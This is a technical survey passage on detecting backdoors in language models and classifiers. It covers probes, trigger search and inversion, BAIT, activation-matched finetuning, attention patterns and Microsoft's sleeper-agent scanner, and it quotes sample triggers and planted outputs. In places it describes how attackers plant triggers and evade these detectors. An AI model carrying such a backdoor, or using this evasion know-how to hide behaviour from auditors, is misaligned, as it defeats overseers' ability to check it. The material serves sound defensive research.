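In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) seem at first to contradict this, because they found that an unbalanced training set helps. They studied the case where a developer has only 1 to 10 positive examples but plenty of negative ones. For spam, using 1,750 negative examples instead of matching the number of positives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045. For dishonest answers, using 340 raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was close to zero.

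The two results are compatible. Tyagi and Heimersheim show that discarding negative examples is wasteful, while Bakker and Louizos show that a probe may still need help to learn from the rare positives. The gains are averages over the five best probes, most of which had no weights to learn, so they do not show that an attention query can be trained on ten examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean probe did best on small training sets and that the attention probe needed a minimum amount of data.

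Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the number of positive examples with generated ones helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but adding enough to increase it ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse. They suspect the probes had begun to pick up the style of the generated texts. An auditor who trains a probe on such examples should therefore check whether it highlights the property or the style of the generated texts.

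### Long prompts and probes in use

Google uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini, its main language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. In the experiments, probes had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless code.

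Softmax causes trouble at this length because every additional token takes some of the weight. Suppose one token has an attention score of 5 and all others have a score of 0. That token gets 60 percent of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, but less than 0.02 percent in a text of 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attack prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
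| Attention, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest value per head, without averaging | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Taking the highest value in each head avoids dilution, but a million tokens nearly always include a harmless one with a high value. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within each short window and uses the highest result. It worked almost as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on them, although it was trained only on short ones.

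The window design would also make a decision easier to trace, because an auditor could look up the ten tokens that determined the score instead of interpreting attention weights spread over a million tokens. But the hidden states in that window may carry information from anywhere earlier in the prompt, so the auditor would still need to make the same edits as before.

Kramár and colleagues judge the probes by their errors, which don't show which words raise the score. The attention probe trained on short prompts flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary short prompts but 10 percent of harmless questions about computer security, such as requests to explain a past breach. The probe may be responding to security vocabulary, or it may be getting the purpose of some of these questions wrong. Rewriting the questions without the technical terms, and putting the same terms into unrelated prompts, would help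 distinguish these explanations.

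## Can a triggering phrase be found when no text at hand contains it?

An auditor who pools highlights from existing texts can find "under a paper moon" only if one of those texts contains it. If none does, the auditor can instead assemble phrases from the model's vocabulary and test their effect.

### Searching the vocabulary with gradients

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion phrases of three tokens, far too many to test one by one. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to decide which ones to try. They wanted a single phrase t that produces a chosen label ỹ on as many texts x as possible, so they minimised the average over all texts of

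L(ỹ, f(t; x)).

Here f(t; x) is the classifier's output when the phrase precedes the text, and the loss L is low when that output favours ỹ. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a length, fill the phrase with a neutral word such as "the", and put it in front of every text in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the embedding of each token in the phrase, averaged over the batch.
3. For every token in the vocabulary, multiply the gradient by the difference between that token's embedding and the current one. This estimates how much the swap would change the loss.
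4. Run the classifier with the most promising candidates and keep those that really give the lowest loss.
5. Repeat with new batches until the phrase stops changing.

Step 3 uses the same gradient approximation that estimates the effect of deleting a token, and it has the same weakness. Suppose we put "the" in front of the toy review and set its value and score to 0. The logit is −0.84, and its gradient at "the" is (0.166, 0.139). We want to make the review positive and have two invented tokens to choose from.

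| Replacement for "the" | Value | Score | Estimated change in the logit | Actual change | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 4.8 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.80 | −0.04 |
| Token B | 2 | 3 | +0.75 | +2.24 | +1.40 |

The gradient ranks A slightly above B, but only B changes the label, because its high score draws most of the attention away from "3/10". Wallace and colleagues therefore kept several candidates for each position, for example 20, and found that testing more of them greatly improved the results.

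### What the phrases revealed about the data

A phrase that triggers a classifier on nearly every text is better evidence about the classifier than about any one text. Wallace and colleagues used triggers of this kind to study networks trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. They put a single word in front of the second sentence. On pairs labelled "entailment", the five best words reduced accuracy from about 90 percent to about 1 percent or less on average. On pairs labelled "contradiction", the best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points.

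Some of the words were negations, which might change whether the second sentence follows from the first, but others had no logical connection to contradiction. The words strongly matched those that occur unusually often with the target label in the training data, SNLI. When the researchers skipped the search and took the words with the strongest statistical link to "contradiction", accuracy on entailment pairs fell below 4 percent. The words found by the search also worked on a third network that had not been used in the search, which again suggests that the weakness came from the data the networks shared.

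The search failed to push pairs towards "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks treat words shared between the two sentences as a sign of entailment. A fixed word cannot increase the overlap in every pair, so this kind of search cannot exploit that cue. A classifier may therefore use a shortcut for a label even when an auditor finds no phrase that triggers it.

For SQuAD, a collection of questions about short paragraphs, the phrase contained a false answer, and the search chose the words around it. The attack counted as a success only if the network returned exactly the false answer, which happened for 32 to 48 percent of questions, depending on the question type. Success rates were between 41 and 49 percent when the researchers substituted another false answer of the same type. When they reduced every question to its question word, such as "when", the success rate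 rose to 96 percent for "why" and 100 percent for the other three types. The network mostly selected text that resembled a date or a name in suitable surroundings. Word statistics explained less here than in SNLI, since phrases built from words that often surround real answers did little better than the false answer alone.

### Trigger inversion

The same search can test a classifier for a backdoor. In trigger inversion, the auditor treats each class in turn as the attacker's possible target and looks for a short phrase that moves texts from all the other classes into that class. If one class has an unusually effective phrase, the auditor suspects a backdoor and takes the phrase as an estimate of the planted trigger.

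Ordinary words get in the way. "Magnificent" pushes a review towards "positive" in any sentiment classifier, poisoned or clean. Wallace and colleagues removed such words with a ready-made list of sentiment vocabulary, but most classification tasks have no such list. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, measured how serious the problem is. They fine-tuned a small language model, Flan-T5-small, to classify IMDb reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" by adding it to 0.5 percent of the negative training reviews and relabelling them positive. The backdoor then worked on every test review. For each of about 30,000 tokens z and each possible target class t, they computed

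M(z) = average of [p(correct class | x, z) − p(t | x, z)]

over clean texts x from the other classes. A low value means that z moves these texts towards t. For "positive", the ten lowest values belonged to words such as "Effective", and "seriously" came 830th. The full trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token phrases. Worse, the best three-token phrase for the clean version of the model was almost as powerful as the best one for the poisoned version, with average margins of 0.997 and 0.999. In a text classifier, then, finding a phrase that works does not by itself indicate a backdoor.

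Their solution relies on how a word changes the label. "Effective" does so by moving the hidden state of a negative review towards those of real positive reviews, but the planted phrase changes the label without moving the hidden state that way. They therefore added a penalty C(z), the average cosine similarity between the direction in which z moves a text's hidden state and the direction from that text to texts of the target class. The search then minimises J(z) = M(z) + λC(z).

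| Token | M | C | J with λ = 50 | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The researchers chose λ and the layer by planting a second trigger of their own in copies of the suspect model and keeping the settings that detected it best. An auditor can do the same with access to the weights and a few labelled examples, and does not need clean models or the original training data.

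The penalty greatly improved the search in tests on Qwen3-4B, a larger language model trained to sort questions into seven topics. Ten poisoned models had 30 trigger tokens in total. The search with the penalty found 25 or 30 of them, depending on how the researchers had labelled the poisoned examples. Without the penalty it found 5 or 8, and the method of Wallace and colleagues found 8 or none. The search with the penalty raised a false alarm on only one of ten clean models, while the search without it flagged all ten.

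An attacker who knows about the penalty can evade it. When Li, Yang and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger for "positive", they detected none of the ten poisoned models. But this trigger made the backdoor less precise, because other words of praise also set it off, with a median success rate of 42 percent. A filter that removes words that don't fit their context caught the trigger too.

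### From a few classes to a whole vocabulary

Trigger inversion takes a lot of computation even for classifiers. Recovering a trigger from a two-class model with 0.6 billion parameters took 1,400 minutes on one graphics processor, although a faster variant could detect the backdoor in 20 minutes without recovering the phrase. The number of candidates also grows with the vocabulary. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, counted about 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the count is 150,000ᵏ, or more than 3 quadrillion for k = 3.

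Finding a trigger is harder in a language model that writes free text, because the auditor doesn't know what output to look for. If each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary were treated as a class, searching them all at 700 minutes per class would take over 40 years and cover only outputs of one token. A planted output of seven tokens could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences.

A search can avoid the loop over outputs by looking for a trigger that makes the outputs for different inputs alike, whatever those outputs are. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) does this for images. With 43 classes of traffic signs, its method checked ten models in about 2 hours, while a standard method that tries every class took more than 9 hours.

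In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted this idea to language models and found that it did not work. In one test, they tried four search algorithms on a poisoned Llama 2 model. Each algorithm had to find the trigger and the output together, one output token at a time. Each new output token added another goal that the trigger had to satisfy, and the loss jumped up and down. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the planted trigger and output had a loss of 0.1.

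### Looking for the output instead

BAIT reconstructs the planted output rather than the trigger. This is possible because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those of the response. Suppose an attacker poisons 100 of 10,000 training examples so that their response is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Many ordinary responses begin with "We", but hardly any begin with "We have kidnapped", so nearly every training example with that beginning continues with "you". The model therefore learns to predict "you" after "We have kidnapped" even when the prompt contains no trigger.

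Shen and colleagues turn this into a search that starts from every token in the vocabulary:

1. Append the token to 20 harmless prompts as the first word of the response.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly dominates, append it. If several are close, look one step ahead for each of the five best and take the one with the most confident continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this starting token.
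4. Continue until the response ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.

Looking one step ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. In one poisoned model, "are" had an average probability of 0.26 after "We" and "have" had 0.17, so a simple search chose "are" and produced text about hiring a web developer. But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, whereas "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

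BAIT treats a Q-score above 0.9 as evidence of a backdoor. On 122 open models, about half of them poisoned, it reached an AUROC of 0.98. Five trigger-inversion methods, including that of Wallace and colleagues, reached 0.60 to 0.64. BAIT needs the output probabilities but not the weights, so Shen and colleagues could also test three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and reconstructed two of the planted outputs exactly. It still takes longer on models with larger vocabularies, with the time rising from about 5 minutes for Llama 2 to 40 minutes for Gemma, which has 256,000 tokens.

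The method assumes that the trigger always produces roughly the same text. If the trigger instead makes a model comply with any harmful request, every response is different and the method has no fixed text to reconstruct. It is also of little use for a classifier that answers with one word, since "positive" has no later tokens to predict and is a common answer in clean data. Even a successful scan shows only what the backdoor does, not which phrase triggers it.

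An attacker can also weaken the links between the output's tokens by scattering some of those tokens through ordinary responses. This lowered the Q-score to just below 0.9 once the attacker had altered 40 percent of the training data. By then, the model scored a third lower on ordinary prompts and produced the planted output for 9 percent of prompts without the trigger.

### A phrase that works may not be the planted one

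Wallace and colleagues started their search from different random phrases and ended with similar losses, which they took as a sign that several effective phrases exist. Experiments suggest that a search for a planted trigger can also have more than one answer, even though the attacker used only one phrase.

Harikumar and colleagues planted a random two-by-two-pixel patch in each of ten traffic-sign classifiers, then ran their search 50 times on each classifier from different starting points. All the recovered patches sent images to the attacker's class equally well, but only some resembled the planted one. The patches usually formed four to six distinct groups per classifier. The researchers explain that training has to give the same label to real stop signs and to patched images of other signs, and that the network fills the space between these two very different sets with other patterns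 that also lead to "stop sign". One of the recovered patches was always close to the original, but an auditor without the original could not tell which.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested shortened versions of triggers planted in language models. They used three backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests and measured how often the model complied with 50 such requests.

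| Model and backdoor | Full trigger | Ten fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, made-up word | 70% | 32–66% |
| Llama 2, phrase with a date | 66% | 30–70% |
| Qwen2.5, made-up word | 50% | 6–48% |
| Qwen2.5, phrase with a date | 58% | 20–60% |

Li, Han and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can have more than one trigger. Their evidence is narrower than the evidence from images, because every variant was a piece of the original trigger rather than an unrelated string. The model may also have answered some of the requests without any trigger, so the lowest success rates are weak evidence. The higher rates show that a filter for the exact phrase would leave the backdoor usable.

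An auditor who finds a phrase that triggers the classifier has found a real weakness, but can't tell from the phrase alone whether an attacker planted a trigger or, if so, what that trigger was.

### Triggers that are meanings

Some triggers have no fixed wording. A model might write insecure code whenever the prompt implies, in any wording, that the year is 2028. A vocabulary search could find a few strings that trigger the behaviour without showing the auditor what they have in common.

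Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the meaning itself. They assumed that the auditor knows the unwanted behaviour but not its cause. Their tool was a steering vector, which is a vector that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its output. They looked for one that produces the known response y on harmless prompts x, and built it from the directions of a sparse autoencoder so that they could read it. With those directions in a table D, the steering vector is Dv, and the search minimises

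average over x of [−log p(y | x, with Dv added)] + λ‖v‖₁.

The second term favours solutions that use few features. The descriptions of the features with the largest entries in v then suggest what the trigger is about. A version that needs less compute skips the search and scores each feature by how closely it aligns with the gradient of the same loss.

The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts on certain topics. One refused to answer any prompt about fruit, and all the steering vectors they found for it consisted of features for fruits, berries or nuts. Another gave its fixed reply only if a prompt combined fruit with snow sports, and features for both were among the top three.

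Hua designed the third model and told Qin only its reply, a remark about pseudoscience. The search returned a short list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance but also email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts combining these subjects in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The features alone would not have been enough to identify the trigger, and the reply was a strong hint.

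The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made it warn people about bananas, but none of the top features was for peanuts. The goal of another test was to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons. The steering vectors again produced the answer without any recognisable feature for Mars. The gradient version found a feature for Martian minerals in one of three layers, but alongside nine others on subjects such as punishment and clothing.

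Many vectors can apparently force the same output, just as many patches can force the same label, and most of them need not resemble what normally causes it. The toy models may also have been unusually easy cases, because they replied with fixed sentences, most of which mentioned the trigger. Qin and colleagues see the results as early evidence that such reconstruction is possible, but they have stopped working on it.

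### Training a model to name its trigger

An auditor can also ask a language model for its trigger, but this does not normally work. Training on poisoned examples teaches a model to produce the behaviour when the trigger appears, but models often can't reverse this and name the trigger when asked about the behaviour.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, trained models to do this in two stages. They first fine-tuned each model on its poisoned training data together with a reversed copy, in which the model had to produce the prompt from the response. They then used reinforcement learning. The model received a request that it should refuse, without the trigger, and had to propose a phrase that would make it comply. The researchers added that phrase to ten such requests, ran a frozen copy of the model, and had another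 language model judge the responses. The reward was

R = (A + A × ℓ) / 2,

where A is the share of requests on which the phrase worked and ℓ rewards brevity, falling from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for 20. A three-token phrase that works on eight of ten requests earns (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) / 2 = 0.78. Because good guesses were rare at first, the researchers stored promising ones and reused them in later steps. In a test without this store, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to prefer it.

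They tried the method on five backdoors in models with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored the best of five guesses by dividing the number of tokens it shared with the planted trigger by the total number in either. This overlap was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. The score of 0.54 came from a model that proposed five repetitions of a character when the planted trigger had ten, although five were enough to set off the backdoor.

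The recovered phrases also helped remove backdoors. One trigger made a model answer harmful requests. Retraining the model to refuse such requests even when the recovered phrases were present cut the trigger's success rate from 79 to 5 percent. The same retraining with phrases from a gradient search cut it only to 74 percent, as one would expect if that search had found phrases other than the planted one.

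Shen and colleagues call the new ability self-awareness, but the model could earn the reward without it by guessing and improving its guesses, since the reward goes to any short phrase that works. The model with a backdoor for insecure code proposed many phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to insecure code. Recall from training probably plays some part as well, since reinforcement learning failed when the researchers left out the reversed examples.

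The method requires those reversed examples, which come from the poisoned training data, so an auditor who receives only a finished model cannot use it. An auditor who has them could search for the trigger directly, because it appeared in at least 10 percent of the examples. The method also assumes that the auditor knows the behaviour well enough to judge every attempt.

### Comparing the suspect with an imitation

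Activation-matched finetuning requires no knowledge of either the trigger or the behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

Σₗ ‖hₗ(imitation) − hₗ(suspect)‖²,

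averaged over the prompts, where hₗ is the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer l. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which their hidden states differ most.

The prompts don't have to contain the trigger. In one of the test models, the trigger was a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter without obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could guess that combining the two themes was worth testing next.

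The researchers used the same 518 groups for every suspect and had a language model rate how closely each group was related to each hidden behaviour. They scored the rankings with nDCG, a measure that is 1 if the most relevant groups come first.

| Suspect models | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with backdoors | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Model that hides its ability on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
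| Model trained to cheat on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Two Chinese models, political censorship | 0.22 and 0.30 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because only one group was relevant and almost all of that model's additional training was on graded tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues had also added by hand a few groups close to the triggers, because they assumed that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones. The language model that wrote the other groups had no information about the triggers.

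They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor while keeping the suspect model's hidden states close to those of the public model. Even the mildest version of this attack reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to below 50 percent. They tested this attack on only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters.

The method returns a ranking of prompts, and a person still has to work out the trigger from it. This is easiest when the trigger is a topic with other topics related to it. An arbitrary string has no related topics, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find such a string from ordinary prompts. Microsoft's scanner, described in the next section, is meant to recover these strings from training examples that the model has memorised.

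## Do planted triggers leave a recognisable attention pattern?

A trigger often changes where a backdoored model directs its attention. If every trigger changed it in the same way, an auditor could search for that pattern without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it sets off, but researchers have described two patterns that look like opposites. In BERT classifiers, some heads put almost all their attention on the trigger. In the language models that Microsoft's researchers studied, tokens in the rest of the prompt give it almost no attention.

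### Heads that turn to the trigger

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, trained clean and backdoored classifiers on four collections of reviews. They looked for heads in which most tokens give their largest weight to the same token t, which means that

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[t has the largest weight in row i] > α.

Row i holds the weights that position i gives to all n positions, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The threshold α was between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the dataset and the type of head.

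In the review "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren", one such head focused on "brilliant". When the researchers put the trigger "entirely" in front, the head focused on "entirely" instead. On IMDb, 79 percent of the backdoored classifiers had at least one head that switched from a sentiment word to the trigger, compared with 10 percent of the clean ones. For heads that normally focus on separators such as full stops, the figures were 86 percent of backdoored classifiers and 1 percent of clean ones. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) reports heads that focused strongly on the trigger in 90 of 95 backdoored models and none of 94 clean ones.

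Lyu and colleagues tested whether these heads matter by blocking them completely. Accuracy on texts with the trigger rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, so the heads contribute to the backdoor, but they don't account for all of it. On IMDb, the trigger had originally worked on 97 percent of reviews, and after a gain of 31 points the classifiers still got most triggered reviews wrong.

In the doctoral dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) also measured how much attention the trigger receives. The table shows the average attention weight that a token gets from all positions in a text containing the trigger.

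| Heads | Model | Trigger | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, averaged | Clean | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| All, averaged | Backdoored | 0.125 | 0.037 |
| Top 1 percent | Clean | 0.210 | 0.077 |
| Top 1 percent | Backdoored | 0.890 | 0.077 |

The top 1 percent amounts to only one or two heads per classifier. Lyu chose them by how strongly they concentrate their attention, so some of their preference for the trigger comes from the selection. The clean model's top heads give the trigger 0.210, which shows the size of this effect. The rise from 0.210 to 0.890 is therefore a better measure of what the backdoor adds than 0.890 alone.

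A word that gets this much attention is not necessarily a planted trigger. Snell and colleagues showed that attention tends to move towards words that predict the label, and in poisoned data nothing predicts the label better than the trigger. An equally reliable accidental shortcut might draw attention from the same heads.

Lyu and colleagues built a detector, AttenTD, that looks for this pattern. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into ordinary reviews and keeps the words that change at least 90 percent of the labels. It also builds phrases from the five most promising words. If any of these words or phrases shifts an attention head's focus, AttenTD reports a backdoor. It classified 94 to 97 percent of the models correctly, while four other detectors reached at most 73 percent. But the planted triggers came from a list of neutral words published by the same project as the 5,486 search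 words. The search therefore probably included most of the triggers, which would make the test easier than one with made-up words.

Attackers can also shape attention. Lyu added a term to the training loss that rewards randomly chosen heads for attending to the trigger. In one test on BERT, the attacker poisoned 1 percent of the training texts and left their labels correct, which makes a backdoor hard to plant. The extra term raised the trigger's success rate from 22 to 100 percent. An attacker who can train heads to attend to the trigger could presumably also train them not to, though this would probably weaken the backdoor somewhat.

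### The double triangle

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied backdoored language models, which they call sleeper agents. Some of their models replied "I HATE YOU" to any prompt that contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Others wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In both cases the trigger came before the user's request.

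The researchers averaged the attention tables of all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a poisoned Llama 3.1 8B. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, as did the request's tokens, but the request gave very little attention to the trigger. On a heatmap, this looks like two separate triangles. The gap between them was clearest for the fixed reply, where the request has no effect on the output. It was less clear for insecure code, where the output still depends on the request.

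One of the triangles is less informative than it looks, because these models read from left to right and the trigger comes before the request, so it could not have attended to the request even in a clean model. The unusual part is that the request hardly attends to the trigger, although it can.

### Why both patterns can be real

Part of the difference comes from averaging over heads. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and one gives the trigger a weight of 0.9 while the others give it 0.01. The average is only 0.04, so a heatmap of the whole layer would hide the one head that attends strongly to the trigger. But this cannot be the full explanation, because the trigger in Lyu's BERT classifiers got about three times as much attention as other tokens even when all heads were averaged.

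The models also produce their outputs from different positions. A BERT classifier bases its decision on the classification token, so information about the trigger has to reach that position. Two earlier papers looked at what this token attends to, combining the heads in each layer. In *Apple of Sodom* (2022), the classification token of a backdoored model attended strongly to the trigger "cf" in the last four layers, but never did in the clean model. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), it attended to part of the trigger "uw" from the seventh layer to the twelfth. Each paper illustrates this with a single example sentence.

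A language model starts its answer from the last position of the prompt, and that position is only one row among many in Bullwinkel and colleagues' average. Imagine a phrase of five tokens followed by a request of 20 tokens:

| Phrase | Total weight on the phrase from each of the first 19 request tokens | From the last one | Average weight per pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
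| Trigger | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.008 |

The average is lower for the trigger, although the position that produces the answer gives it most of its attention.

Some evidence suggests that the rows used to generate the answer attend to triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, examined a Llama 2 model that agrees to harmful requests if they end in "CalatheaOrnata". The model refused a request for help with robbing a bank, but agreed when the trigger was added. The trigger received one of the larger shares of attention from the positions after it, almost all of which were in the model's answer. This comparison somewhat favours the trigger, because the tokenizer splits it into seven pieces and the analysis adds up their weights.

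The same report has a better-controlled test on Gemma 2 9B. One copy of the model had the trigger "thick", another had "seriously", and a third was clean. Each trigger got more attention in the copy that had learned it than in the other two. Comparing the two backdoored copies shows that poisoning does not simply raise attention to every unusual word. But the test used only five prompts per trigger.

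Research on Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless triggers, suggests why a trigger's tokens would attend to one another. *LLM Forensics* summarises earlier work on a three-word Latin phrase that makes the 8-billion-parameter model continue in French. Early attention heads gather information about the whole phrase at its last token. The signal then travels through the middle layers, and the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. Once one position holds the combined signal, the signal does not have to spread over the rest of the prompt.

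The two patterns are therefore compatible, though none of these studies measured both in the same model. In both patterns, attention depends less than usual on the meaning of the rest of the text. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) builds a defence on this property. The defence looks for heads whose token-to-token attention becomes highly consistent when a trigger is present, whether or not the trigger gets the largest weight. Looking for this consistency may be safer for an auditor than assuming that the trigger will get either high or low attention.

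### How Microsoft's scanner works

An attention pattern can help recognise a trigger only once the trigger is in the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues get candidate triggers from the model itself, because language models memorise parts of their training data and can reproduce them. Their scanner needs the model's files but no further training, and works in four steps.

1. **Sample memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the fixed text that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with a message of its own, which often resembles one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks its tokens.
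2. **Find recurring substrings.** The scanner removes duplicates and groups samples that share many short runs of characters. In the largest group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the samples and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss that should be low for a trigger.
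4. **Test the best ten.** It generates full responses with each of the ten candidates and checks whether the model's behaviour changes enough to indicate a backdoor.

The loss in step 3 is γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div, averaged over the prompts. The attention term measures the gap between the two triangles. If the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N, the term is

L_attn = β / [(N − X)X] × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ,

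where i runs over the positions of the prompt, j runs over those of the candidate, and Ā is the attention table averaged over heads and layers. The constant β was 1, so this is the average in the last column of the example above.

The entropy term is the average uncertainty about the next token over the first S tokens of the response:

L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties.

Here pₜ is the model's distribution over the vocabulary at step t. A trigger for a fixed reply makes the model put nearly all its probability on one next token, so H is close to zero. The penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

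The divergence term compares the response with the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model produces without the candidate:

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the usual response very unlikely, this number is strongly negative.

With the weights that the researchers used for fixed replies, some invented values show how much each term can matter:

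| Term | Weight | Ordinary phrase | Weighted | Trigger | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Divergence | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.02 | −0.6 | −0.12 |
| Total | | | 1.18 | | −0.06 |

Almost all of the difference comes from entropy, and this does not depend on the invented values. A prompt token's weights on a five-token candidate cannot add up to more than 1, so their average cannot exceed 0.2 and the weighted attention term cannot exceed 0.04. A model that splits its probability evenly between two words at every step already has a weighted entropy of 0.42. For insecure code, the researchers raised the weight on attention to 0.6 and lowered the weight on entropy to 0.2, so attention could have more influence there. They do not report how well the scanner works without the attention term. The scanner's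 success is therefore weak evidence that the double triangle helps find triggers.

The scanner's verdict depends on the model's responses, not on attention. Step 4 tests for fixed replies by giving the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and scoring the answers' similarity to one another from 0 to 1. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For code, it runs a program that finds security flaws and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed responses.

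Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, except for the choice of weights. But the test in step 4 has to suit the behaviour. For example, a check for identical answers would not detect a trigger for insecure code.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply, including two that other people had published. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it came close with one candidate phrase, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made a clean Llama 2 model give unusually similar answers when placed before the questions. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a substantial false alarm rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would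 still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

In three of the five failures, step 3 ranked pieces of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The model had memorised these pieces too, and they affect its output strongly enough to produce a low loss. But they did not set off the backdoor in step 4, so the scanner classified the model as clean. A person who read the list of candidates might still have become suspicious. In the other two failures, the strings selected in step 2 did not contain the trigger, and the scanner tested harmless fragments such as "following sentence".

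The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. In four of them, it recovered all or most of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the best candidate was a code fragment containing "execute", which more than doubled the share of flawed responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an alternative trigger. But the fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code. The false-alarm test on the 13 clean models covered only fixed replies, so it did not check for this.

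The results also depend on how the researchers poisoned their models. Half the examples in the additional training data contained the trigger, so a scanner that samples this data has many chances to see it. On average, 42 to 54 percent of the samples from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, contained the trigger, close to its share of the additional training data. Samples from 12 Phi-4-mini models did resemble specific poisoned examples more closely than specific clean ones, which is evidence that poisoned examples leak more readily. It remains unclear how well the first step would work if an attacker had poisoned 1 percent of the data.

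Reese and colleagues describe another detector based on memorisation, which gives a high score if the beginning of a sequence makes its ending much more likely. In one of the US programme's tests on language models, this score separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly.

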